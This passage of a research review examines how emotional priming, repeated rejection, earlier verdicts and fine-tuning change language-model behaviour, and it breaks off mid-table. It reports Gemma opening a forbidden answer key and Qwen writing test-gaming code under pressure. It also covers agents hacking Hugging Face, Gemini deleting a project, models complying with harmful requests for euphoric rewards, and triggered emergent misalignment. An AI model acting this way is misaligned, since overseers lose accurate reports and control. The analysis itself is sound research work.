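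The remaining models were GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model played as three kinds of agent. The "Query" agent saw a list of its past results, the "ReAct" agent also wrote brief reasoning before each choice, and the "Reflexion" agent kept notes on its strategy and updated them during play. Without any induced emotion, the agents learned to favour the better decks, and the Reflexion agent learned most like people do.

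Induced emotion had no reliable average effect on how well the agents played, either over the whole game or in the first 40 rounds, where the human effect had appeared. Most differences between an emotional and a neutral condition were not statistically significant. But each condition had only 18 games, so a difference had to reach about two-thirds of a standard deviation to be significant. The experiment is good evidence against a large, general effect, but it could easily have missed moderate effects in particular models.

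Ho and colleagues then examined anger more closely by counting how many of the four decks an agent tried in its first ten draws. In the Query agent, anger reduced this number by 0.85 standard deviations for Qwen3-4B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B. For GPT-oss-20b and Llama, the estimates were increases of 0.33 and 0.56 standard deviations.

Anger also affected how soon some agents committed to a deck. Ho and colleagues defined commitment as the start of the first run of three identical choices. The Query agent with Qwen2.5-7B committed about 11 rounds earlier in the anger condition (p = 0.0003), a result that would remain significant after correcting for the 12 combinations of model and agent tested. With GPT-oss-20b, anger delayed commitment.

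These changes had no consistent effect on the score in rounds 21 to 40, possibly because an agent that commits to a deck before learning much is about as likely to settle on a good one as a bad one. Its scores would then vary more from game to game without changing much on average.

When the Reflexion agent with GPT-oss-20b drew mostly from the losing decks in the first 20 rounds, it recovered less well in the next 20 in the anger condition than in the neutral one. Ho and colleagues interpret this as lower sensitivity to penalties under anger. Qwen3-4B showed a weak version of the pattern, but only the GPT-oss result was significant. The researchers looked for such patterns after finding no general effect, so the results need to be repeated on new games.

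The scene also appeared only once, before the first draw. By round 40, an agent had a long record of wins and losses to go on, and a paragraph about an imagined quarrel may have had little influence. Ho and colleagues suggest adding or removing emotional memories during the game to find out when they matter.

### Priming a reasoning model with fear and anger

Larger effects appeared when researchers told a model to simulate an emotion. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested in-context priming, which gives models emotional personas or short scenes together with instructions to take on a specified feeling. It compared this method with activation steering on tasks from economics and psychology. Most of the results on preferences come from one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B.

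A typical task offered the choice between a sure payment S and a gamble that pays G with probability p. The gamble's expected advantage is

ΔEV = pG − S

With a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100, for example, ΔEV is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = $5, so the gamble pays more on average. Tak and colleagues varied the amounts and fitted the model's choices to

P(gamble) = σ(τ · ΔEV + b)

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, τ measures how strongly the payoff affects the choice, and b is a general leaning towards or away from gambling.

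Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure payment to the gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal (ΔEV = 0). When primed with fear, even mild fear, it almost never gambled at any payoff tested. Anger made it gamble more often, including when the gamble paid less on average. Research on people finds shifts in the same directions, but fear had a much more extreme effect on the model.

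Primed fear also made the model's choices almost insensitive to the payoff. If it had only lowered b, the model would have needed a larger expected gain before it gambled, but it would still have accepted a sufficiently generous gamble. Activation steering towards fear made the model more cautious but left it sensitive to the payoff, which is closer to how people behave, though these effects were smaller and less reliable.

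The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. Under priming, a model would calculate in a calm tone that the gamble had the higher expected value, then turn it down because the user wanted it to show fear. Steering made the reasoning itself sound frightened. Tak and colleagues call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking".

Reasoning before answering made models' preferences more consistent with four basic rules of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. It also made their decisions more sensitive to induced emotion. When models answered without reasoning, inducing an emotion often changed little beyond the style of the reply. This pattern resembles Forgas's prediction that mood matters more when people think longer, but the mechanism may be different. The primed model seems to use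 the emotion as a premise in its argument, while Forgas supposed that mood affects what people remember and how they interpret it.

Inducing emotions made models' choices slightly less consistent with the rules of rational choice, and stronger inductions had a larger effect. But this measure would be a poor way to detect the effect of fear, because a model that turns down every gamble can have quite consistent preferences and still be useless as a financial adviser.

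Turning down a favourable gamble after fear priming counts as a loss of capability only if the model was asked for the option with the highest expected value. If it was asked which option it prefers, the refusal is a matter of taste. Running both versions with the same priming would show whether fear impairs the model's ability to identify the option with the higher expected value or only changes which one it prefers.

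Priming reproduced only some of the effects seen in people. Anger led Qwen3-4B to assign harsher punishments, and sadness and disgust made it reject more unfair offers. But neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much the model relied on stereotypes, and priming had no consistent effect on how much help it gave to welfare claimants. Sadness also made the model slightly more averse to gambles with unknown odds, whereas in people it has reduced that aversion. The effects were more stable in structured choices, such as gambles, than in judgements about written scenarios.

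### Euphorics

Richard Ren and colleagues, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), searched for "euphorics", inputs that a model would choose over almost anything else. Some are readable text, such as one written for Qwen 2.5 72B that lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and the company of friends. Others are images that look like coloured noise to people, but that the models describe as kittens, smiling families or gardens.

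The researchers optimised these inputs using only forced choices, in which a model picks which of two things it prefers. They did not reward happy-sounding text or reports of a good mood, so if an input also changes these, it must affect more than the model's forced choices.

Several measures did change. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of *AI Wellbeing*, reports that the model's rating of its own state rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and that its free text became more positive, by 0.48 on the researchers' sentiment scale. Euphoric images also raised a model's score on the AI Wellbeing Index from 79.3% to 96.3%. The Center for AI Safety defines this index as the share of interactions that don't produce a confidently negative experience, where "experience" refers only to how the model behaves.

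Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending conversations, and the models used it more often in very negative ones. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, based on an interview with Ren, that a euphoric image made a model less likely to end a conversation.

In another test, a model chose repeatedly among four options that looked alike. One showed it a euphoric image, and the others showed pleasant, unpleasant or strongly dispreferred images. The model had to learn by trial and error which was which. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the euphoric image 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

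This decision is about the image itself, and it shows that the model will seek out something it was already known to prefer. A stricter test would look at choices unrelated to the image, such as whether to approve a risky piece of code.

In the nearest test of this kind, Ren and colleagues offered models a euphoric image as a reward for complying with requests they should refuse. The models complied somewhat more often, though according to the walkthrough the increase was usually no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases below 5. Because the image was a reward, the models may have responded to the incentive rather than to a better mood. Showing the image first and then making an unrelated request, without promising another image, would distinguish these explanations.

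*AI Wellbeing* describes euphorics as improving functional wellbeing without hurting capabilities. The walkthrough lists five capability tests on which they caused no meaningful drop. MMLU, the mathematics test MATH-500 and the programming test HumanEval have answers that a program can check. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and MT-Bench uses another model to mark open-ended replies.

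These tests are broad enough that general confusion is an unlikely explanation, but the shorter ones can miss small losses. The 95% confidence interval is about ±3.5 points for a score of 80% on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and about ±5.5 points for a score of 85% on HumanEval, which has 164. MMLU has enough questions to detect smaller changes but, as with steering, may miss damage that would appear in longer answers.

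A simpler explanation for the happier tone is that the model interprets the image as showing pleasant things, which makes pleasant replies more likely, as a cheerful story might. The best test would therefore compare the euphoric image with an ordinary picture of kittens that the model describes in equally positive terms. If the euphoric image still had a larger effect on unrelated replies, pleasant content alone couldn't explain the difference.

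An image optimised to make one model cheerful has little or no effect on another, even though images optimised for either model look like noise to people. Strangeness alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. This specificity also limits what euphorics can reveal about everyday use, because a user is very unlikely to produce such an image by accident.

### Changed tone and changed decisions

Emotional inputs seem to change a model's tone more easily than its decisions. A model can write warmer feedback on an essay and still give it the same grade. The warmer feedback might make the writer too confident about handing in weak work, but it doesn't show that the model's standards have fallen. Asking for a grade as well as comments would let researchers measure both tone and standards.

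Decisions changed most when the prompt told the model to act as though it had the emotion. An imagined scene, which left the model to infer whether the emotion was relevant, changed some agents' early choices but had no reliable effect on their results. The two studies don't establish whether the instruction caused this difference, because their setups also differed. Both used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but Tak and colleagues used it with extended reasoning and stated the odds, while Ho and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version that had to learn the odds as it played.

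Schwarz and Clore found that people's low mood had much less influence on their judgements when they were given another explanation for it. *Sparks of Rationality* notes that priming makes the source of the emotion obvious, which tends to weaken its effects in people. To test how a model responds, a researcher could prime it with fear and then state that the feeling has nothing to do with the gamble. If the model went back to choosing by payoff, it had probably been treating the fear as relevant information or as an instruction. If it still turned down every gamble, the priming would have had an effect that the model couldn't simply set aside.

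In all these experiments, the emotional material comes from outside the task. Failure at the task itself may work differently, since Jhaveri and colleagues made Gemma more likely to open a forbidden answer key by rejecting its answers, without naming an emotion or asking the model to show one.

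## What conversation history and repeated failure do to later behaviour

Users noticed how one model reacted to failure before researchers measured it. In August 2025, Business Insider and Futurism reported that Google's Gemini sometimes fell into bouts of self-criticism, with comments such as "I am a failure", and that Google was working on a fix. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, also cite accounts of Gemini deleting a user's entire project after such an episode. Press reports can't show how often this happened, or whether the self-criticism led to the deletion rather than both resulting from the agent running out of ideas.

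Emotional language also appears when agents work without a user. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Their reasoning often expressed excitement, but Jhaveri and colleagues count the report only as evidence of emotional wording, because it doesn't demonstrate an effect on behaviour. To test for an effect, researchers would need to compare these runs with similar ones in which the agents expressed no excitement.

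### Rejecting every answer

Soligo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for repeated failure by giving nine models tasks and rejecting every answer, whatever its quality. Many tasks were impossible number puzzles, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step, although the model was told that a solution existed. Others were simple questions, such as the capital of France, and ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most rejections were plain, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." In one set of puzzles, the user was aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic instead.

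The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, found the most negative sentence in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10. An apology for repeated mistakes scored 1 or 2, and a reply that broke down into capitals and crying emojis scored 9 or 10. A second judge rated a sample of 260 replies and came within a point of the first judge's score on 78% of them. Because the score depends on a single sentence, a long reply has more chances to receive a high one.

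Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on its first reply to 5.5 on its eighth, after seven rejections. More than 70% of its eight-turn runs scored at least 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Repeated failure doesn't affect all models in this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised itself heavily but remained coherent, while GPT-5.2 and OLMo stayed almost entirely technical. Brief further training removed nearly all of Gemma's high scores.

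Reassurance helped less. The researchers told Gemma that it was naturally calm and added encouragement to each rejection, for example by saying that proving a puzzle impossible would also be a win. In three-turn conversations, this lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

Three further tests show what produced the rise:

- When the user replied "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, scores stayed flat, at about 1.7 on the puzzles and 0.2 on the ordinary requests. Working on an impossible task for many turns was therefore not enough.
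- When the researchers kept the rejections but hid Gemma's own earlier replies, the average on the puzzles rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see what it had written.
- When they put the whole history into a single message from the user, the average reached 5.7 by the eighth turn, much as in an ordinary conversation.

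Gemma's own replies amplify the effect, which is consistent with each distressed reply making another more likely. The last test also shows that, unlike with a person's mood, an evaluator can exactly reproduce whatever state Gemma is in by using the transcript to start a new conversation.

How long the effect lasts depends on what comes next. Soligo and colleagues cut off extremely frustrated replies 200 tokens before the end and had several models continue them. None consistently returned to a calm tone. But when Jhaveri and colleagues followed a series of rejections with an unrelated question about a refrigerator, Gemma's frustration score fell to nearly zero. Changing the subject may remove the frustrated tone more easily than continuing the same reply, although a calm tone wouldn't prove that the model's other tendencies were back to normal.

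### Performance under frustration

*Gemma Needs Help*, by Soligo and colleagues, doesn't measure whether repeated rejection makes Gemma perform worse, although Jhaveri and colleagues credit it with showing this. The puzzles have no correct solution, so Gemma couldn't do worse at them. The factual questions have right answers, but the researchers scored the replies only for frustration. An appendix describes an earlier version of the test that included some solvable puzzles, but it also reports only frustration scores. The paper includes standard tests of mathematics and science, but these compare the original Gemma with the retrained one, and neither model took them after a series of rejections.

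Gemma's worst replies probably lower its accuracy, since a reply that has broken down into fragments and emojis is unlikely to contain a correct solution. That would be a loss of coherence, though, and would not show that a milder state had damaged its reasoning. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mostly produced self-criticism, with little change in what the models did.

Models occasionally refused to continue. Gemini 2.5 Flash told one user that it would no longer respond to messages such as "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Two models also replied differently to a question about a "De Monsa rule", which probably doesn't exist. After several rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated that it didn't know of the rule and declined to invent one, while the smaller Gemma 3 12B apologised for its "unacceptable" performance and then placed the rule in US copyright law. The contrast is only suggestive,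 because these are single replies chosen for their high frustration scores, and Gemma might have invented an answer without any rejections.

### Rejection and the forbidden answer key

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether rejection changes what Gemma 3 27B does. They first confirmed that rejection raised frustration by comparing each conversation with a control that had the same task and number of turns but no rejections. After seven rejections on a puzzle, Gemma scored 5.8 for frustration, compared with 3.1 in the control. After four rejections on an ordinary request, it scored 4.6, compared with 0.3. Rejection made more difference on the ordinary requests because the puzzles elicited some frustration even without it.

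The main experiment used 72 new scenarios, each run three times. The user gave Gemma up to seven rejections or the same number of neutral replies. Gemma could then misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false claim or quitting. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. The 95% interval for the increase is 11 to 20 percentage points.

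Almost all of the increase came from the 38-point rise in how often the model opened the answer key. In one reply, the model wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now read the file.

Rejection left Gemma no worse at correcting arithmetic solutions, so the experiment comes close to a dissociation. It also used only ordinary text, which avoids doubts about whether a steered model's state could arise in normal use.

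Jhaveri and colleagues don't state a bound on the arithmetic result. They say only that Gemma was no worse after rejection, although they set a bound of five percentage points when they compare retrained versions of Gemma with the original.

A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation here than on an easy benchmark, because the original Gemma caught only about 40% of planted errors in a related test. The smallest shift that fits the answer-key result is 1.6 in log-odds against the right response. If Gemma's success varied from one attempt to the next, a shift of that size would cut a 40% success rate to about 12%.

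It is less clear that the answer-key result reflects a general state, because the rejections had little effect on the other forms of misbehaviour. The rejections also gave Gemma information that the neutral replies did not. After being told seven times that its answer is wrong, a model has a practical reason to look for another source, even if nothing resembling frustration is involved. An experiment could separate these explanations by rejecting Gemma's answers on one task and then offering it the key to another task it hasn't tried.

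Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether misbehaviour was linked to frustration inside the model. Each standard deviation increase in the reading on a frustration or desperation probe was associated with about 1.3 times higher odds of misbehaviour, after adjusting for the number of rejections. The judge's rating of how frustrated the reply sounded didn't predict misbehaviour, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the wording of an agent's reasoning.

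Although the internal state predicted misbehaviour, steering gave no evidence that it was a cause. Adding the desperation direction to Gemma's activations lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 points, and adding a random direction of the same length lowered it by 4.2. The experiment used only weak steering, so stronger steering might have had an effect. Gemma 3 27B is also an unusual model to generalise from. It expresses far more frustration than most, yet it was one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of hidden valence on choice.

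### Emotional tone and permission to take a shortcut

What the user says after a failure can also affect the model's later behaviour. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small open-weight model, four coding tasks with impossible restrictions. One task was to add up a list of any length in constant time without a loop or a built-in sum function. The model saw some of the tests for its program but not others. After the model's first attempt, the user sent one of eight follow-up messages, and the model gave a final answer.

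The messages differed in content as well as tone. The "pressure" message said that only the visible tests mattered that day and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. The "urgency" message said the system was down and asked for something that worked on the visible inputs. The "threat" message warned that the project might be cut and said that nobody was checking the hidden tests. The "shame" message compared the model unfavourably with others on the team, and the "approval" message said that senior leaders were watching, but neither offered a shortcut. Each message had 20 runs.

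| Message | Mentioned a shortcut | Acknowledged the problem | Passed all visible tests | Passed these but failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Shame | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pressure | 11 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Shortcut language appeared only after the three messages that mentioned visible tests or inputs, and mostly after the one that explicitly permitted a shortcut. Usman concludes that permission matters more than stress in general. This seems plausible, but the first two columns are weak evidence for it because a program filled them in by keyword search. The shortcut keywords include "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", and the pressure message contains both, so a model that repeated the user's words would count as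 mentioning a shortcut. Similarly, the calm message contains "cannot" and "general case", which count as acknowledging the problem.

The last column is better evidence of a shortcut, because a program tailored to the visible tests should pass them and fail others. This happened in three of 20 runs after the pressure message and none of 20 after the calm one. A difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

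The visible test results suggest an effect that the keywords missed. No program can meet the restrictions, so one that passes every test has presumably broken them, for instance by using a forbidden loop. Ten programs passed all the visible tests after the approval message, compared with one after the calm message, and nine of the programs written after the approval message also passed the hidden tests. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003), even considering that it was the largest of seven comparisons with the calm message. The model may therefore have been more willing to ignore a restriction when told that senior leaders would judge the result, although nobody had given it permission.

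Even this may not be an effect of emotion. The calm message tells the model that the task can't be done honestly and asks for a truthful answer, so it isn't a neutral baseline. The approval message implies that the team needs something to show. To isolate tone, an experimenter would have to vary only how warmly or harshly the user expresses the same information and request.

Usman repeated the calm and pressure conditions with a slightly larger model, Qwen 3.5 2B. It acknowledged the problem in 15 of 20 runs after the calm message and in 2 of 20 after the pressure message. In this second experiment, neither model produced a program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, so the clearest sign of a shortcut didn't recur.

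### How earlier verdicts affect later ones

A conversation can change a model's judgement even if it contains no failure or emotional language. Companies use models to review code and moderate comments, and often put many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL*, short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments" (Temkit, 2026), tested whether earlier verdicts in such a conversation affect later ones.

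Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged every item ten times in a fresh conversation, and ten times in each of several conversations that already contained between 5 and 50 verdicts on other items. These earlier verdicts were accurate, and they were 90% "no" in some conversations, 90% "yes" in others and evenly split in the rest.

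In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most common answer differed between the fresh conversation and the one with a history. Chance can explain only part of this, because in about 88% of comparisons the model had given the same answer every time in the fresh conversation. Even if half of the remaining 12% had changed by chance, that would account for only six percentage points. As the margin account predicts, answers tended to change most on items where the model had been inconsistent in the fresh conversation, although such answers also vary more by chance.

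The direction of the change is less clear than Temkit suggests. The bias score for each item is

BS = P(r | history) − P(r | fresh conversation)

where r is "yes" after a mostly positive history and "no" after a mostly negative or balanced one. The last column below follows from this formula.

| Earlier verdicts | r | Average bias score | Change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | No | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
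| Half and half | No | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | Yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Temkit averages these scores to −0.054 and reports a shift of about five points towards "no". But a negative score in the first two rows means that "no" became less likely. Other results in the paper support this reading. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of only 13% on the code questions, and both one-sided histories raised it. After a balanced history, the same model scored −0.30 on those questions, which can't mean that "yes" fell by 30 points, because it started at 13%.

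The earlier verdicts seem to have made the models more lenient. A run of "no" verdicts raised approval more than a run of "yes" verdicts did, so the models weren't simply imitating the majority. Contrast may explain this, since a borderline program may look better after a series of bad ones. But a balanced history had almost as large an effect, so much of the change may come from having seen any examples of good and bad work.

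That could even improve the judgements. A third of the code samples were meant to be clearly good, so a reviewer that approves only 13% is probably too strict. A control experiment suggests the content of the history matters more than its length. Fifty factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, changed GPT-4.1 Nano's score by only −0.05. Llama 3.2 3B's score changed by −0.18 with factual questions and −0.45 with balanced verdicts.

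On average, five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty, whereas repeated rejections raised Gemma's frustration turn by turn. Temkit also reports that five one-sided verdicts have the same effect wherever they appear among 45 balanced ones. That test can't show whether position matters, because a fully balanced history produced almost the same scores.

These results also suggest a risk in using a model to judge open-ended behaviour. If the judge grades many replies in one conversation, earlier replies may affect how it marks later ones, so an apparent shift in the tested model could be a shift in the judge. Grading each reply in a fresh conversation removes this influence but costs more.

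## Training that changes behaviour while benchmark scores hold

Comparing a model before and after training shows how much its behaviour can change while benchmark scores stay the same. In some cases, it also shows that training made the model more sensitive to what a user says. These comparisons can't show that a model entered a temporary state, because the effects of training last into every new conversation, unlike the effects of earlier rejections or verdicts.

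### Five models trained to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports the final results of an experiment in which the researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close friend without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

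Before and after training, each model answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. Two of the researchers also marked a sample of 235 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and 86% of them.

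Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. For instance, when asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral Small replied that many believe he escaped and cited declassified documents in support.

The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, but most models reached that range only when the user added something to the question, such as a false belief ("I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France) or an expression of sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"). The table shows the increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points averaged over the four tests, using figures from the 2025 draft by Ibrahim and colleagues.

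| Model | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

All the models, including the originals, were less accurate when users stated a false belief. In those cases, the warm models' error rate was on average 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to endorse the belief.

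### The effect of a sad user

Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness had the largest effect of any emotional or social context in the study, widening the gap between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points on average. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not significantly change the gap, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points. The effect of sadness varied by model, widening the gap in Qwen and both Llama models but narrowing it in GPT-4o and Mistral.

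Before the training, sad messages changed each original model's average accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues found similarly small effects from emotional sentences placed before benchmark questions. After the training, sad messages lowered Qwen's accuracy from 73.0% to 60.8% and Llama 8B's from 70.5% to 58.1%.

Each of these drops was measured within a single model, with the same weights throughout. They are the state-dependent part of the result, and the training created them. An evaluator who asked the warm Llama 8B only the plain questions would have found almost no change. But the study measured single replies, so it doesn't show whether a sad message would still affect the model's answers several turns later.

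### Scores on the standard benchmarks

The draft also reports the five models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Each cell gives the score before and after warmth training.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% → 55.2% | 77.1% → 75.2% | 97.9% → 98.3% |
| Mistral Small | 70.5% → 70.5% | 84.9% → 82.2% | 51.5% → 52.1% |
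| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.7% → 82.9% | 86.3% → 86.4% | 99.0% → 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.4% → 83.3% | 89.3% → 88.9% | 95.4% → 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% → 82.2% | 85.9% → 86.7% | 98.7% → 98.5% |

Ibrahim and colleagues count Llama 8B's fall on MMLU as the only exception to the stable scores. GPT-4o's fall of 2.1 points on MMLU was probably real too, since the 95% intervals before and after training don't overlap. On GSM8K, each score's interval extends about two points either way, so the test could have missed a small loss.

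Unusually, Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU while its errors on the plain questions rose by only 0.2 points. A benchmark can therefore detect damage that other factual questions miss, as well as the reverse.

The questions on which the warm models made more errors also had right answers, and GSM8K also uses free-text replies, so format alone doesn't explain why some scores held. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task matter.

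Temperature may explain part of the contrast between the benchmarks and the other tests. The researchers ran MMLU and GSM8K at a temperature of 0.2 and the other four tests at 0.8. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2 higher than its rival's and the training cuts this lead to 1. At a temperature of 0.8, the probability of the right answer falls from 92% to 78%. At 0.2, it falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the MMLU questions in free text at 0.8, with and without a sad message.

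### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a "cold" version of the same conversations, with direct, concise and neutral replies. After this training, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower across the conditions. Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3% to 85.4%. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

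This is good evidence that the style of the replies caused the errors. The evidence that warmth itself was responsible is weaker, because the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold GPT-4o than for the warm one.

Shorter replies and fewer refusals seem to account for little of the effect. Adjusting for the warm models' shorter replies reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Some warm models also refused less often. The original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50, and the analysis excludes refusals. If the extra answers were often wrong, they could explain part of the Llama models' increase in errors on medical questions, but GPT-4o and Qwen declined few medical prompts before or after training.

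Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to tell the original models to be warm. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it tests more directly what context can do. The effects were weaker and less consistent. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions but fell by 3.7 points when the user was both sad and mistaken.

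### Training Gemma to stay calm

Training can also remove an unwanted behaviour without affecting benchmark scores. Soligo and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, which had responded to repeated rejection with escalating self-criticism. They collected 280 pairs of Gemma's replies to impossible number puzzles. Each pair contained a calm reply and a frustrated reply to the same puzzle at the same point in the conversation. They then trained Gemma on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which made the calm replies more probable relative to the frustrated ones.

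After one pass through the pairs, the share of replies that scored at least 5 out of 10 for frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell on factual questions and ordinary requests, although the training used only number puzzles.

Training Gemma simply to imitate calm replies didn't work. One version made Gemma's replies to some puzzles almost twice as long, and another made it express slightly more frustration. Soligo and colleagues suggest that longer replies gave Gemma more chances to express emotion.

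The researchers compared the original Gemma with the successfully retrained version on two sets of competition mathematics problems and on tests of graduate-level science, difficult reasoning, common misconceptions and emotional understanding. They found no reduction in any score. An evaluator could not have used these scores to predict which version would break down after seven rejections and which would stay calm. The researchers used only subsets of the mathematics tests and did not give an upper limit for the possible loss, so a small decline remains possible.

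The retrained model was still vulnerable when it had to continue an extremely distressed reply, with 38% of its continuations scoring at least 5. Someone who tested it only in fresh conversations would overestimate how well the training worked.

Soligo and colleagues found evidence that retraining changed Gemma's internal state as well as its tone. They measured how strongly the model's middle layers favoured words for negative emotions. When processing the same frustrated text, the retrained version showed much weaker signs of anger and sadness than the original. Retraining only the later layers, which might have been enough to change the wording, did little to reduce the frustration.

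### Emergent misalignment

The changes in warmth and calmness were close to what the researchers had trained for. In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported a much less predictable result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

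*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding and later work on it. Asked a set of eight open-ended questions, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as advice to have a husband killed. The original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

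The misalignment can also depend on context. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. The model later gave misaligned answers only to messages that contained the trigger, so an evaluator who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong. The rate of misaligned answers also rose when the researchers required answers in the form of Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

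### Free text and multiple choice

Betley and colleagues also followed versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during training, checking every ten steps. They sampled free-text answers to the eight questions and recorded the log-probability that each model gave to a misaligned multiple-choice option. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code. The log-probability of the misaligned option kept rising in the insecure models but levelled off or fell in the secure models. Fewer than a tenth of the insecure models' free-text answers were misaligned.

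This experiment shows that multiple-choice questions can detect a change in disposition if researchers record the probability of each answer. Scoring only the model's top choice is much less sensitive. For example, if the log-probability of a misaligned option rises from −10 to −7, that option becomes 20 times as likely, but the model would still pick it less than once in 1,000 attempts.

### Did capability hold?

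A badly damaged model may produce harmful or false answers, so a rise in misalignment is hard to interpret without capability scores. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured both misalignment and capability. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice, and tested them for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data.

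For each behaviour, they calculated the shift

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model always shows the behaviour. If a rate rises from 50% to 70%, for instance, Δ is 0.4.

The capability measure is the average change in score on GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. A separate measure is how many of the open-ended replies were coherent. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

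| Model | Average shift towards misalignment | Change in capability | Change in coherent replies |
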